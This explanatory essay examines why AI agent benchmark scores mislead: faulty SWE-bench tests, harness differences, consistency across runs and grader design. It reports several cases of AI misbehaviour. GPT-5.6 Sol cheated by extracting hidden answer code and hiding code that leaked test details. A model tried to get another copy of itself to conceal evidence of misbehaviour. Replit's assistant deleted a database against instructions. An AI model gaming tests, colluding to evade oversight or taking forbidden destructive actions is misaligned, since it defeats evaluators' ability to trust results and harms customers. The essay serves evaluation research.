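The February audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% total applies only to these problems, which were more likely than the rest to have faulty tests because a model fails when a test rejects good repairs. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The other 362 problems are unlikely to have tests that are much too strict, since o3 kept passing them, but their tests could be too lenient, which an audit of failures would not find.

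A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, leaving little room for genuine improvement. Some models could also pass flawed tests by recalling what the tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

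To look for such knowledge more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their original fixes, such as exact line numbers. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model had seen.

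OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately.

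| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 did not consistently solve | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4%, 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken lies between the last two figures. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It could also be lower, because OpenAI conducted the audit itself and reported no independent check. OpenAI's models compete on this benchmark, although the finding also casts doubt on their scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings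 because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. That supports OpenAI's decision to abandon the benchmark, but not its 30% estimate.

A model can pass some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these passes are explained by tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The model still passed at least 36 tasks with other main faults, perhaps by guessing the unstated requirement or by having seen the solution. Faulty tests can therefore make a score too high as well as too low, so simply adding the broken tasks back would not correct it.

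### Whether cheating counts as failure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests.

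| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

In a hypothetical trial, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester discards those runs and 60% if cheating counts as success. METR's time horizon estimates differ by much more, partly because they depend heavily on a few very long tasks. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of those tasks.

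METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which suits a customer who wants working software. But the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass the tests by any means, which might interest someone guarding a computer system. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success in all three figures.

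METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### One model, two harnesses

A score can also change when the model, the tasks and the definition of success all stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how few moves the model needs compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model each state of the game and passes the model's moves back to the game. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses.

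| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These came from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when both use maximum effort.

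OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two features turned on. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect in its own runs with GPT-6 Astra.

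Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and argues that a truly general AI should be able to manage with its own notes. A customer who will use the model with OpenAI's features learns more from the other score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% from OpenAI's harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. With the standard harness for both models, Astra scored 62.7% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

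### Succeeding every time

Most published scores come from one attempt at each task. A business that gives an agent the same kind of job every day also needs to know how likely it is to succeed every time. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

The result is better if the failures cluster on certain tasks. The table compares three imaginary agents that each succeed in 90% of single runs.

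| Success rate on each task | One run | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The third agent always fails the same task, so its failures never interrupt a run of successes on any other task, whereas the first agent's failures are spread over all of them. For a given average success rate, the chance of eight successes is lowest when every task is equally hard. The third agent is also easier to use safely, because its owner can find the task it fails and give that task to a person.

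Testers can estimate these chances without running many separate groups of eight. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the proportion of groups of k runs in which every run succeeds is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, or 54%. The tester then averages this proportion over all the tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a set of banking tasks that uses this formula, cautions that the result is a probability for new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the conditions stay the same.

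Two larger trials tested current agents. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had agents complete spreadsheets for an audit of an invented company, using an average of 179 files, and ran 11 models eight times on each of 45 tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 507 business requests, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, and ran each one 20 times. The last column below shows the share of tasks an agent would complete successfully in every run if all tasks were equally hard.

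| Trial | Model | One run | Every run | Every run if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, 8 runs | Best of 11 models | 69.2% | 44.4% | 5% |
| Business requests, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | Under 0.1% |
| Business requests, 20 runs | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Business requests, 20 runs | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | Under 0.1% |

The failures are concentrated in certain requests. Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half of the business requests in all 20 runs, which would be almost impossible if it had a 66.5% chance of completing each one. Large differences in consistency are not visible in single-run scores. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi K3 by 9 points in a single run, but by 30 points in the share of requests completed in all 20. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the requests at least once, so a developer who kept retrying until it succeeded could greatly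 overestimate its reliability.

In *Bank-World*, a Gemini model and a Claude Opus model attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. Gemini succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and Opus on 17, but Opus succeeded all eight times on six tasks, while Gemini did so on none.

In the audit trial, a spreadsheet passed only if it met every applicable criterion, about ten on average. An agent that met each of ten criteria 96.4% of the time, independently, would pass only 69% of the time. Such strict scoring is reasonable if one wrong figure makes the spreadsheet unusable, but much less so if a reviewer can correct it in a minute. Huang and colleagues warn that a spreadsheet that passes may still contain errors that the criteria don't cover.

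### Why runs differ and what an average hides

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary business software, attributes the differences between runs to early choices that lead to very different later steps. The differences were largest on complex tasks involving several applications. Huo and colleagues note that an agent repairing software often takes more than 40 steps. If each of 40 steps has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, the agent succeeds only 67% of the time.

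Average scores hide much of the variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one model, GLM-5.1, five times under the same conditions. The model's overall score barely changed, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet of the 32 cases, it passed the formal checks every time in 15, failed every time in one and had mixed results in the other 16. *AgentLens* chose this model because it was strong enough to finish many cases but inconsistent enough to vary, so the proportion of mixed results would probably be lower for the best models.

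A model's average score varies enough between passes through a benchmark to mislead people who compare models. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models. The score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even with random word choice turned off.

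Suppose two models' scores each vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a 3-point lead after one run of each could easily be luck. If the tester averages five runs of each model, that standard deviation falls to about 0.9, and a 3-point lead is hard to explain by chance. Repetition reduces this noise but not the errors from flawed tests, which recur in every run.

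### Rewording an agent's instructions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require searching the web and handling files, and on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated airline customers. The researchers ran each task five times unchanged and also with five rewordings that a language model wrote. They also added technical problems, such as tools that failed 20% of the time and dates in an unfamiliar format.

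The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the proportion of successful runs on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. A high score therefore isn't necessarily good, since an agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Across 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

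Most models still performed well when tools broke or formats changed, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded, for example with "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". The effect varied widely between models. Rewording did little harm to most of the newest ones on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions are possible. Several models did noticeably worse on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

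The researchers measured the effect of rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals. This ratio can hide changes in individual results, because new failures and new successes can cancel out. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning of the instructions, which would make an agent look worse than it was. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it is unclear how far the results apply to later models.

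Flawed scoring affected this study as well. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Accuracy was considerably higher on those tasks than on the full set. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, since an agent that gives a right answer with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve. Bad answer keys therefore explain some of the apparent failures, but not why agents succeed in one run and fail in the next.

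### Auditing tests and combining graders

Audits find real faults, but even careful ones miss some. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers to each, and keeping 500 that seemed fair. At least 82 of those 500 turned out to be flawed. AI agents can now do some of the auditing, but they flagged lenient tests in 4.1% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 9.4% for engineers. Auditors should also examine tasks that models pass, because an audit that starts from failures will mostly find tests that are too strict.

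OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write problems for testing models. The tests could accept any working repair from the start, and if the developers kept the problems private, models could not have seen them beforehand. Writing new problems costs far more than collecting old repairs, and the developers might still leave something out of the descriptions.

Using several graders can help if they check different things. Li and colleagues compare the company's records with the required result after each request, and reject extra changes as well as missing ones. An agent can therefore complete a request in any order that works. In many of the failed runs, the agent had made valid changes and ended normally, so a grader that checked only for error messages or a polite final reply would have missed the failure. For 30 of the requests, Li and colleagues also check the reply, for example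 for a required disclosure.

More graders do not automatically make the verdict more accurate. Suppose two graders each accept 10% of wrong results and reject 10% of right ones, and their errors are independent. If both must accept a result, only 1% of wrong results pass, but 19% of right ones fail. If only one must accept it, 19% of wrong results pass and 1% of right ones fail. Testers have to decide which error is worse. The 1% figures are too optimistic if the graders are similar language models that make the same mistakes.

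### Reading transcripts and monitoring agents in use

A final result may not reveal how the agent got it. A transcript records the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned, so it can reveal that an agent copied the answer instead of working it out. The transcript of GPT-5.2's reasoning showed where the model had learned of the unstated parameter. Transcripts can also show that an agent failed because the test was faulty.

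Huo and colleagues note that a long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. Few people can read many records of this length, so testers often ask another language model to do it. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for broken rules, such as incorrect refunds, and acknowledged that its judgments can also be unreliable.

Transcripts are also less useful if a model learns to hide what it is doing. METR approved of OpenAI's policy of not training models on how their written reasoning looks, because such training could encourage concealment. Even so, in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that if later models show less bad behaviour, they may just be better at avoiding detection.

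OpenAI found these incidents by monitoring the model's use inside the company. Monitoring can find rare failures that a trial would probably miss. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and pays the wrong amount once in 1,000. A trial of 300 refunds has only a 26% chance of including such a mistake, but in regular use the agent would make one about once a day. Someone still has to notice the mistake, and by then the money has been paid. A company can usually correct a refund, but some actions are much harder to reverse. Rabanser and colleagues cite the coding company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a customer's working database despite instructions not to.

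They recommend that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work, and that these levels rise with the agent's independence. An agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten may be useful to a programmer who reviews every change, but would be unacceptable if its changes took effect without review.
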